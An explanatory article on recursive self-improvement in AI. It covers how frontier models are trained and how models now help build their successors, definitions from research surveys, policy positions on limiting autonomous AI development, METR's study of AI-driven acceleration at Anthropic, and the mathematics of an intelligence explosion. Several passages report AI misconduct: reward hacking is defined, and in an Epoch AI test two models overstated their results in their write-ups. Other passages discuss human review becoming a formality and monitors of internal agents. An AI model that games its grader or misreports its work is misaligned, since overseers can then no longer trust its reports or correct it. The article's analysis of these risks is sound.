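# AI Systems That Build Their Successors: Whether They Would Be Safe to Deploy, and Who Decides

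## How AI models are built, and what it means for one to build the next

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training software, not a person, sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the model does better on some body of text or set of tasks. One continuous round of this process, called a training run, can occupy many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A small number of companies make them, including Anthropic (the maker of Claude), OpenAI and Google.

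For most of the history of AI, people did all the work of making a model. They now hand a growing part of it to existing models. This is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI models are used to build better models, which then help build still better ones. RSI comes in degrees. In the extreme case, full RSI, models would keep building their successors with no human direction or understanding. No company has reported doing that. It is hard to judge how close present practice comes to full RSI without knowing what the work consists of and which parts people and models each do.

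### From pretraining to release

Companies differ in the details, but a frontier model usually goes through pretraining, reinforcement learning, testing, use inside the company, and release.

In pretraining, software runs a huge amount of text through the model and adjusts its weights to make it better at predicting what comes next. The model gets most of its general knowledge at this stage. People choose the model's design, size and training data, pay for the computing power and decide when the run starts. AI does much of the engineering. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's own systems in May. Claude also repairs training runs. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster. In about two hours, Claude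 traced the fault to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix, which would normally take a person two or three days.

Anthropic also gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

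A model fresh from pretraining can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. Engineers therefore give it tasks and score its attempts, and the training software makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This process, called reinforcement learning, depends heavily on the grader, which may be a person, a program that runs tests, or another model. A model can learn to earn high scores without doing what the designers wanted the score to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. People still decide which abilities and manners to train for, but models increasingly supply the tasks and the grades. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 research papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and counted 318 that deal mainly with automatic graders and how to improve them.

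In the testing stage, staff and sometimes outside evaluators measure what the model can do and look for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour. They choose what to test and which results would worry them. Models also do part of the marking. Anthropic uses one copy of Claude to judge whether another finished an engineer's task without needing correction, so Claude produces some of the evidence about how good it has become.

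The company's own staff then use the model, often before the public can. During this stage, called internal deployment, one generation of models starts to help build the next. Much of the help comes from agents, which are models that use tools in a loop until they reach a stopping point. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on Anthropic's busiest internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action before it runs. A slower system reviews the records afterwards and passes about 50 cases a week to people.

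The final step is external release, which makes the model available to customers or the public, either through a service or as downloadable weights. People decide whether to release the model, and AI has a supporting role, such as screening requests for misuse.

Across these stages, people and AI models divide the work more by level of responsibility than by type of task. Anthropic compares the levels to those of a career. A junior employee gets a task that someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken button. A more experienced employee gets a goal and chooses the method, and the most senior employees decide which problems deserve attention at all. Claude can now find its own method for solving a loosely stated problem, and it matches or beats skilled people at running a well-specified experiment. Anthropic still sees large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue.

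### Good's argument and the "seed AI"

The thought that this last gap might close, and what would follow, is older than any of the technology. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing, set it out in 1965, in a passage that Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes at length. It has few steps:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity.
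2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design machines better than itself.
4. Each better machine could do the same again. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

Good leaves part of the third step unstated. Being better than people at design does not by itself enable a machine to improve on its own design. But if people built the first ultraintelligent machine, its design is the best that people can do, and a better designer ought to be able to beat it. The fourth step also requires that the gains not shrink from one generation to the next, and that the thought, experiments and hardware needed to find them not grow faster than the machines' ability. Good's definitions establish what such a machine could do, but not that either condition holds, so they leave open how fast the improvement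 would happen and whether it would happen at all.

Good's argument also starts from a machine that is already superhuman at everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk who popularised the term recursive self-improvement, later proposed a less capable starting point, the "seed AI". This program could change its own architecture as well as learn new facts. It could begin well below human ability in most respects, provided that it was good enough at improving itself. Turing had made a similar suggestion, to build a machine like a child's mind and then educate it.

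Neither picture quite fits what companies do now. Yudkowsky's seed is a single program that edits itself, whereas Claude helps people train a different model, with new weights, on a computing cluster that Claude does not own. In his essay, Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. The most sensible answer is probably a line of models, together with the tools, data and procedures that produce them, rather than any individual model. A definition then has to specify which changes to the models, tools, data and procedures count as self-improvement.

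### What makes self-improvement recursive

Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, offer an exact one. They begin from ordinary machine learning, in which a program learns if its performance at some class of tasks improves with experience. They then separate three things that can change:

- The policy, *h*, determines how the system does its tasks. It includes the weights and also any prompts, memory and tools.
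- The inductive bias, *B*, is the set of choices that govern how the system learns its policy, such as the training objective and the rules for selecting data.
- The update function, *U*, is the procedure for revising those choices.

An instruction to run tests before submitting a piece of code belongs to *h*. A rule for picking which corrected examples go into the next round of training belongs to *B*. With a prime for the version that the system keeps for its next cycle, one full cycle looks like this:

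*h′ = A(B, h, E)*

*(B′, U′) = U(B, h′, F)*

Here *A* is the learning process, *E* is new experience, and *F* is feedback on performance and on earlier attempts at improvement. The first line describes ordinary learning. The second line makes the process recursive because *U*, the method of revising the learning choices, appears on both sides. The current method produces a new one, which the next cycle uses.

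Many systems that sound recursive fail this test. Software that searches automatically for good training settings changes *B*, but the search rule stays as its programmers wrote it. A 2023 system called Promptbreeder evolves both the prompts that a model works from and the prompts that rewrite them, but a fixed procedure still governs the whole process. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from the 2000s, would go further because it could rewrite any of its own software, including the part that searches for proofs, once it had proved that the rewrite would be useful.

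Pu and colleagues divide a cycle into four stages: the system diagnoses a limitation, proposes changes, evaluates them, and adopts those that pass. In their example, a coding agent keeps submitting patches without testing them. The agent diagnoses the habit from its record of failures, proposes a new standing instruction to run tests first, evaluates the instruction on coding problems set aside for the purpose, and adopts it if the results are good. Adopting it changes only *h*, while the weights and everything about how the agent learns stay the same.

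Suppose the agent instead changes how it is trained. It rewrites the rule that selects training examples so that more of them show how to correct a missed test. Then it runs a trial round of training and keeps the new rule if the resulting model does better. This changes *B*, and therefore every later round of training.

So far a fixed procedure has produced each new selection rule by counting failures and adjusting a single rule to match. In the recursive version, the agent proposes replacing that procedure with a search over several candidate rules. It runs trial cycles with the new procedure, *U′*, under the same outside criteria and total budget. If the resulting models are good enough, the agent adopts *U′* and uses it to revise its training in later cycles. To claim that the recursion itself helped, one would also have to show that *U′* yields better updates than the old procedure would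 have in comparable conditions.

The objective and the acceptance tests are set from outside the system and stay fixed throughout, and Pu and colleagues allow that people may still approve the changes. Chen and colleagues instead classify self-improving systems by what improves and by how far the loop is closed. What improves can be behaviour in use, the weights, the evaluator that defines "better", or the research process itself. A system has a human in the loop if a person reviews each change. It has a human on the loop if an automatic signal drives the changes while people audit the outcomes and decide on deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes without human review.

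Chen and colleagues then distinguish bounded self-refinement from open-ended RSI. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator. Open-ended RSI also changes the criteria or the mechanism of improvement, with no fixed point outside the system to measure against. By this standard, the coding agent is still doing bounded self-refinement even after it has rewritten its own update procedure, because its acceptance tests stay the same. Pu and colleagues would call the same agent recursive.

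The acceptance tests seem to be the more important of the two markers for safety. As long as they stay fixed and outside the system's control, people have some way to tell whether a new version is better or merely different. Nearly all the work that Chen and colleagues surveyed keeps a human on the loop. But they surveyed only published papers, and they point out that outsiders can see what frontier companies do only to the extent that the companies choose to publish it.

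### Four activities that share a name

The research literature puts "self-" in front of almost everything, and at least four quite different activities go by the name of self-improvement.

In the most modest form of self-improvement, a model drafts an answer, criticises it and writes another. Its weights do not change, so the improvement disappears when the session ends. Chen and colleagues report that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying to do so can make their answers worse. In a study of literary translation with nine models, revision improved fluency and style much more reliably than faithfulness to the original. Newer systems mostly base the criticism on something external, such as the result of running the code.

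The effects of training on self-generated data last longer, because training changes the model's weights. For example, a model might write many solutions to a set of mathematics problems. A checker then discards the wrong ones, and the next round of training uses the rest. The method is limited by what the checker can verify, so it works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers, and less well where answers are hard to check.

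An agent can also rewrite its own harness, the software around the model that includes its standing instructions, tools, stored memory, and rules for when to stop. If the agent has access to those files, it can edit them, and the edits accumulate from one session to the next even if the model's weights never change. This is the most literal kind of self-modification now in use. People can read these edits directly, which they can't do with a change to billions of weights.

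In the last of the four activities, AI conducts AI research by proposing hypotheses, running experiments and looking for better algorithms. Any model that a company trains afterwards can benefit from the improvements, not just the system that found them, which is why this activity bears more than the others on whether AI could build its own successors.

An ordinary customer can already see an AI build another AI on a small scale. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist and game theorist Vincent Conitzer describes asking a commercially available AI to train as large a language model as it could, from scratch, in whatever computing environment it had. He gave no real detail on how to do it, and the AI trained a small language model without further help. When he asked for a better one, it tried and evaluated all kinds of changes, apparently with some success.

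Conitzer acknowledges that the small model was not very good and was nowhere near as capable as the AI that made it. Scale matters enormously in language models, and an ordinary user gets little computing power. The exercise mostly shows that AI can carry out many of the necessary steps automatically, and it leaves open whether AI can find radically new ideas that people could not. The process also wasn't recursive, since the small model did no work on a further one. But inside AI companies, Conitzer notes, more capable models work with fewer restrictions and far more hardware. If scale accounts for most of the difference between a small model like this one and a frontier model, a few real algorithmic improvements might be enough for an AI to train something better than itself.

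Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, lists six stages that people tend to treat as one: delegating tasks, automating tasks, automating a whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement, and intelligence explosion. In his view, none of these amounts to the next. He points to software engineering, where AI already writes nearly all the code for many teams. These teams ship somewhat faster but still need engineers, and it remains unclear whether users are much better off. This is a fair warning against reading too much into figures for AI-written code. It is weaker as a forecast, because better accounting software does not write its own next version, whereas a better AI model might.

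### Cases at the edge

At an event held by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI in October 2026, one working group tried to list the conditions under which going ahead with RSI would make sense. Conitzer, a member of the group, recalls that they soon found they had to define the term. They had to decide, for example, whether it counts as RSI if people still do some steps and AI merely speeds up the rest, which already seems to be true today. In the group's harder examples, people had almost nothing left to do.

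In the first case, AI writes all of a company's code while people choose the goals. Writing code is not enough to meet Pu and colleagues' definition of self-improvement. The system must also revise how later models learn, and then revise its way of doing that. If it does, the human choice of goals does not disqualify it, because the coding agent in their illustration doesn't choose its objective either. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme also takes the objective as given and does not assess whether it is still the right one. Both surveys can therefore classify a system as highly self-improving even when people choose its goals, which is the most consequential job.

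Anthropic has run a small version of this case. In April 2026 it gave a group of Claude agents the open research problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent roughly a week on the problem and closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the known floor and ceiling on performance. The agents closed 97 per cent over 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 in computing costs. The research took little human labour. The agents designed every experiment, while people picked the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Anthropic adds that the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. Nothing in its account suggests that the agents went on to change how they themselves learn, which strict recursion would require.

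In the next case, AI proposes every step and people only approve. For Pu and colleagues this can still be RSI. For Chen and colleagues a person who reviews each change is a human in the loop, which puts the case about as far from a closed loop as their scheme allows. Conitzer doubts that having a "human in the loop" would mean much. People may stop understanding what is going on and let it continue because the AI argues that it is safe. He compares them to a judge who is deciding on bail and sees that an opaque program has marked the defendant as high-risk. If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple system in a familiar setting, engineers will find it even harder to contradict a superhuman system about a more capable one. The volume of work adds to the problem, and Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude produces it. People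 who approve changes are directing the process only if they have their own grounds for saying no and the time to find them. Otherwise, the arrangement meets the description of full RSI, which is defined by the absence of human direction and understanding.

In the last example, AI does everything except supply the hardware, which people still do. People contribute no direction, so on any sensible reading this is full RSI. They can still slow or stop the process by withholding chips or cutting the power, which is an important safeguard. But nobody in this example understands what the system is building, so they would not know when to intervene.

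### Where the danger begins

Two people with a stake in the matter draw the line between acceptable and dangerous recursion differently. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes for himself in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, distinguishes weak recursion from strong. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron to make more iron and stronger alloys of it, railways carried the materials for more railways, and programmers write software with software. Ball considers this the normal pattern of technical history. In strong recursion, a technology can autonomously plan and carry out the development of its successor. As far as Ball knows, this has never happened. Even humans do not do it, since each generation builds on the knowledge of the last but nobody designs better brains for their children.

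Ball distinguishes weak recursion from strong by looking at who specifies the tasks. The evaluator METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Ball suspects that human researchers wrote most of the specifications, following objectives set by managers, and considers the finding good evidence of weak recursion but almost no evidence of strong recursion.

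Conitzer's experiment doesn't fit either category very well. The AI planned and built a model with almost no human specification, but it lacked the ability to make that model a successor worth having. An AI can evidently have autonomy without that ability, and a test based only on who writes the specifications could miss a system that is autonomous and still acquiring the ability.

Ball thinks it is a bad idea to let AI control the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight, and would support laws against it worldwide. Ball wants people to stay in control "in actual fact" as well as in name. This standard rules out the hardware-only case, and also the approval case wherever approval has become a formality. Ball considers it weak recursion when AI writes the code and people really do choose the goals. Weak recursion could still raise risks sharply, for instance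 in cryptography or chemical design, so Ball wants outside evaluators, incident reports and audits. Ball thinks it would be a mistake to ban the use of AI to improve AI.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sees recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a spectrum. In September 2026 he wrote that RSI "is starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic", according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026). His November essay, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), calls full RSI, the far end of that spectrum, "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". He thinks today's AI cannot yet achieve full RSI but may be able to in the near future.

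The research group Epoch AI has numbered the levels of such a spectrum, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic places about a quarter of its AI research and development at AL4 and none at AL5. Narayanan suspects that even AL5 describes autonomy over single tasks, which would fall short of an AI building its own successor.

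News accounts differ slightly on where Amodei's far end begins. In Freedom Bunker's summary, full RSI means that a model builds its successor with no human involvement. Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*, a Romanian news report that draws on Politico, describes AI creating its successors almost entirely on its own. The word "almost" matters because without it a company could escape the description by keeping one employee to click "approve" or to order chips. Digi24's wording covers both of those cases, and Amodei and Ball agree about them.

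Amodei and Ball disagree about what to do before that point. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for legal speed limits to prevent full RSI. He proposes a fixed waiting period after training, during which a company may not use a new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. The rule would cover even a company whose staff choose every goal and understand every result. Amodei does not call that company's work dangerous in itself, but he treats it as the stage at which to slow down. Ball regards it as weak recursion and a reason for closer inspection. The mathematician Olle Häggström finds even Amodei's position far too mild. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) likens the present course to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and says the only sane thing to do is stop the car.

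The choice between Ball and Amodei depends largely on whether weak recursion tends to become strong recursion without anyone deciding it should. Anthropic's own account, in which the human role narrows at every step of development, suggests that it might. Ball's best counter-argument is that safety work depends on the same recursion, because every frontier company relies on capable models to monitor its agents, harden its security and do alignment research, which tries to make a model's aims and behaviour match what people intend. Anthropic's waiting period exempts safety work, which partly answers this objection. But someone at the company must still decide which research counts as safety, and Ball observes that research on alignment and on the inner workings of models can also improve capabilities.

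## How much AI speeds up its own development, and whether the process could run away

How soon weak recursion could turn into strong recursion depends on how much AI already speeds up the research, and on whether each gain makes the next one come sooner. For a long time, outsiders had little evidence except the companies' own figures. The most thorough outside study so far comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures what frontier models can do. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, although they give it free access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

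### METR's study of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal records and questioned its researchers to find out whether the company's progress had sped up, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether anything was likely to hold it back. They published their findings in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

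Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of how efficient its training had become, figures on computing power, staff numbers and spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research that models had done on their own. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces METR's list, which also includes about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic turned down a few requests as too sensitive. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

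METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI designed to combine results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models over time and compared the slope before and after October 2025. Unreleased models are dated by when most employees gained access to them, instead of by a launch date.

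METR estimates that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The newest points on the graph are three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 when it released a smaller model, Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

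The real uncertainty is wider than that interval. Brinsa points out that the interval allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models. When METR varied its assumption about the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. After weighing all the evidence, including some they could not publish, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

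METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It subjectively estimates that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration in October 2026, though other causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers disagreed with one another about AI's share. One told METR that the team used to skip some experiments because coding a single idea could take two days, and that AI now lets them test many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

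Anthropic's staff gave a much larger number for their own work. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. People put little effort into their answers, and speeding up individual researchers does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

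METR has learned to be careful with such answers. In a 2025 trial described by 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics education site, software developers expected AI tools to shorten their tasks by 24 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with the tools. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may not have become better at judging their own speed. METR's survey of AI use from May 2026 therefore separates speed from value. Someone with an AI assistant may use it to do many extra jobs quickly that were not worth doing before, which raises speed much more than value. METR's review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, also from May, criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size and framing, among other things.

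METR found that AI was mostly helping people do research, and that models had not yet made the most important contributions on their own. But staff described early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of training, and METR expects such work to matter more soon. The acceleration has therefore come while people still supply most of the direction, so it is evidence of weak recursion in Ball's sense.

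### What Anthropic left out

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It told METR that it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces in full. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could serve as a "roadmap for others to go faster". He agrees with many of METR's conclusions and adds that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research.

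This is a reasonable ground for secrecy, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement more than METR itself thinks ideal. The redactions most affect the discussion of cause. Most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure is missing, although anyone can redraw the graph of benchmark scores.

An earlier episode shows how a company's public account can leave out important details from its private one. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2", which is a threshold in its safety policy. In a private version of the same document, the company's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that it was "plausible" the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97. METR concluded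 that the public version understated the acceleration, and in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) it said that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

No comparable study exists for the other frontier companies. The research organisation RAND has found that there is no systematic reporting on AI's role in AI research, so the best evidence about the whole industry comes from one company that chose to allow a study.

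### Other explanations for the doubling

Critics have mostly accepted that Anthropic sped up but have questioned the cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer, points out that something similar had already happened at OpenAI. Progress at the frontier roughly doubled in pace in the second half of 2024, when companies began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI's scores began rising faster at that time, and Anthropic's sped up by a similar amount about a year later.

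Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents were not good enough at the time. Nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speed-up may come from the same change in training methods, arriving later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) lends this some support. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models.

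METR accepts part of the argument. It says it may have overstated the acceleration, partly because Anthropic's early growth rate was unusually low, and it thinks causes other than AI were important at the start. The dispute is about what has kept the pace up since. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that a burst of hiring, a store of new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it has lasted. But OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, without much help from agents, so Anthropic's continued growth along a steeper line doesn't settle the dispute. If the line steepened again, a late start would be a much less convincing explanation.

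METR's graph is open to more than one interpretation. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew it in several ways and suspects a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its largest family of models, Mythos, followed by a moderate acceleration. A line with a jump and a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the data quite well, but the newest unreleased models score too high for a jump alone to fit. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and dprkay takes them to be different versions of the same underlying model. If so, the unreleased models add fewer independent data points than they seem to.

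Karthik Tadepalli raises a different problem in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models. But a company also needs computing power to test ideas, and if AI makes its researchers more productive, the company has good reason to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research:

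*rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45*

Here "software" means everything that improves a model other than more computing power, such as better algorithms and data. If labour, including AI labour, and research computing power grow by the same factor, then under these exponents labour accounts for 55 per cent of the gain and computing power for 45 per cent. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration.

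This conclusion is inferred from Anthropic's incentives, because there are no public figures for what the company did. It also depends on what counts as a cause. If the company bought the extra computing power only because AI had made its researchers faster, then in one sense AI caused the whole gain. But separating AI's direct contribution from that of the extra computing power is important for policy, because limits on research computing power could slow the process even if the models kept improving.

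### What models can do without people

METR's study covers people and AI working together. The process could run away only if AI needs little or no human help, and the evidence on that comes from other tests.

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best models managed about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with about seven months in METR's original study of six years of models. The models also match or beat the skilled people METR tested on most of its coding and optimisation tasks.

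This trend comes from several companies' public models, so it is good evidence that the recent speed-up isn't peculiar to Anthropic's index. It doesn't show what caused the speed-up. If a model succeeds at a 27-hour task only half the time, someone has to check whether each attempt worked.

Claude's share of Anthropic's code passed 90 per cent in September, according to an October securities filing reported by Infobae, and each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. In June, when the increase was about eightfold, Anthropic warned that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality and that the figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. That warning applies even more to the new figure. If code were what limited progress, Anthropic should have sped up by far more than a factor of two.

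Success rates on loosely specified work are more informative. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of Anthropic's hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development under human supervision in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's models supplied the ratings behind that estimate, but lenient ratings would not easily explain such a large increase.

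Models do much worse when they have to come up with a new idea. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised and that the models had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they had already seen the human method and still did not fully solve the task.

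Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, reached a similar result using a different method. They gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers judged the results and rejected both.

These tests cover only one training method and two research questions, too little to establish how good models are at research in general, and companies have stronger models than the ones Epoch AI tested. Still, the results fit METR's findings rather well. If AI does most of the work of running experiments while people decide which ones are worth running, a company can speed up a great deal even though its models fail when left alone. Such a company is not yet close to full RSI, but it could get close quickly if its models' judgement improved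 as fast as their engineering has.

### The mathematics of the feedback

If models reach that point and AI does all the research, whether progress keeps speeding up will depend mainly on how fast good ideas become harder to find.

Economists and AI forecasters use *r* for the number of times software quality doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Software quality has doubled when the same chips can do twice as much useful AI work, including research. If *r* is 1, quality doubles each time total research doubles. A lower *r* means that research runs into diminishing returns more quickly.

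The feedback works as follows:

1. To double software quality once, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*).
2. To double it again, cumulative research has to grow by the same factor from a larger base. The second doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the first.
3. AI is doing the research, and after the first doubling the same chips do twice as much of it in a day.
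4. The second doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the first. The same ratio applies to every later doubling.

At *r* = 0.7 the ratio is about 1.35, so each doubling takes about 35 per cent longer than the last, and progress continues but slows. At *r* = 1 every doubling takes the same time. At *r* = 1.2 the ratio is about 0.89, so each doubling takes about 11 per cent less time than the last.

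Small differences in *r* have large effects over time. If the first doubling took six months, ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times better, would take roughly 27 years at *r* = 0.7, five years at *r* = 1 and just over three years at *r* = 1.2. At *r* = 1.2, the doubling times shrink so fast that the formula gives infinitely many doublings within about four and a half years. That can't happen. Algorithms can only get so efficient, so *r* would have to fall below 1 at some point. The model can show whether an explosion would start but not how far it would go. When Good assumed in 1965 that each machine could improve on the last, he left open whether *r* would be above 1.

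Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives a value of about 0.8, based on the history of the chess program Stockfish. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a central value of 1.2 for AI software, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Each doubling would take 2.8 times as long as the last if *r* were 0.4, and about 0.6 times as long if it were 3.6.

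None of these estimates is firm. Chess programs are a narrow case, and estimates for frontier AI rely on rough measures of software quality and research effort. The estimates also come from a period when people did the research, and returns may diminish at a different rate when AI does it. Anthropic probably has better data than anyone outside it, because it has records of how efficient its algorithms have become and how much work went into them. METR saw historical data of this kind, but the public did not.

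The doubling at Anthropic does not by itself show that *r* is above 1, because a one-time increase in research labour would speed up progress for a while at almost any value of *r*. If *r* were above 1, the scores would rise at an ever faster rate. So far the scores since October 2025 look roughly like a straight line, although there are signs that some growth rates have recently risen further, according to METR's summary.

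Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that even a straight line implies a continually rising contribution from AI. As the easy ideas run out, it takes more and more research to stay at the new pace, and the human workforce is growing no faster than before. She warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes a slower projection by Benjamin Todd, who extends Anthropic's automation figures and finds Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly close to doing all of it by the end of that year. Both projections extend a short and recent trend, so they are more useful as warnings about how little time there might be than as predictions.

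### What could hold the process back

Research needs computing power for experiments as well as AI labour, but the simple model includes only the labour. This omission may be the most serious reason to doubt a runaway. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that engineers who write code several times faster will soon be waiting for time on the cluster. They still need chips, power and clean data to find out whether an idea works.

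Cotra's calculation gives a sense of how much labour this can absorb:

1. A model's capability depends on both its software and its training computing power. If growth in computing power has not sped up but overall progress has doubled, software progress must have sped up by more, perhaps two to three times.
2. Software progress in turn needs both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important and only labour has increased, labour must have risen by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times.
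3. The easiest ideas have already gone, so the present figure must be higher still, perhaps ten times.

On this reasoning, AI helps Anthropic's researchers about as much as living through ten days for every day that passed outside would. Cotra notes that this is close to the staff's own estimate of 12. The agreement is not strong evidence, because METR gives the polls little weight and Cotra's figure could change substantially with any of the assumptions. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt had thought even a fourfold gain of this kind very unlikely at the time.

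The same reasoning implies weaker feedback. Suppose AI supplies all the labour, the stock of chips for experiments stays fixed, and Greenblatt's formula holds. When software quality doubles, labour doubles but research speeds up only by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.5. Each doubling of quality then takes 2^(1/*r* − 0.55) times as long as the last. At *r* = 1.2 that factor is about 1.22, so progress slows down, whereas it speeds up in the simple model. An explosion would need an *r* above about 1.8.

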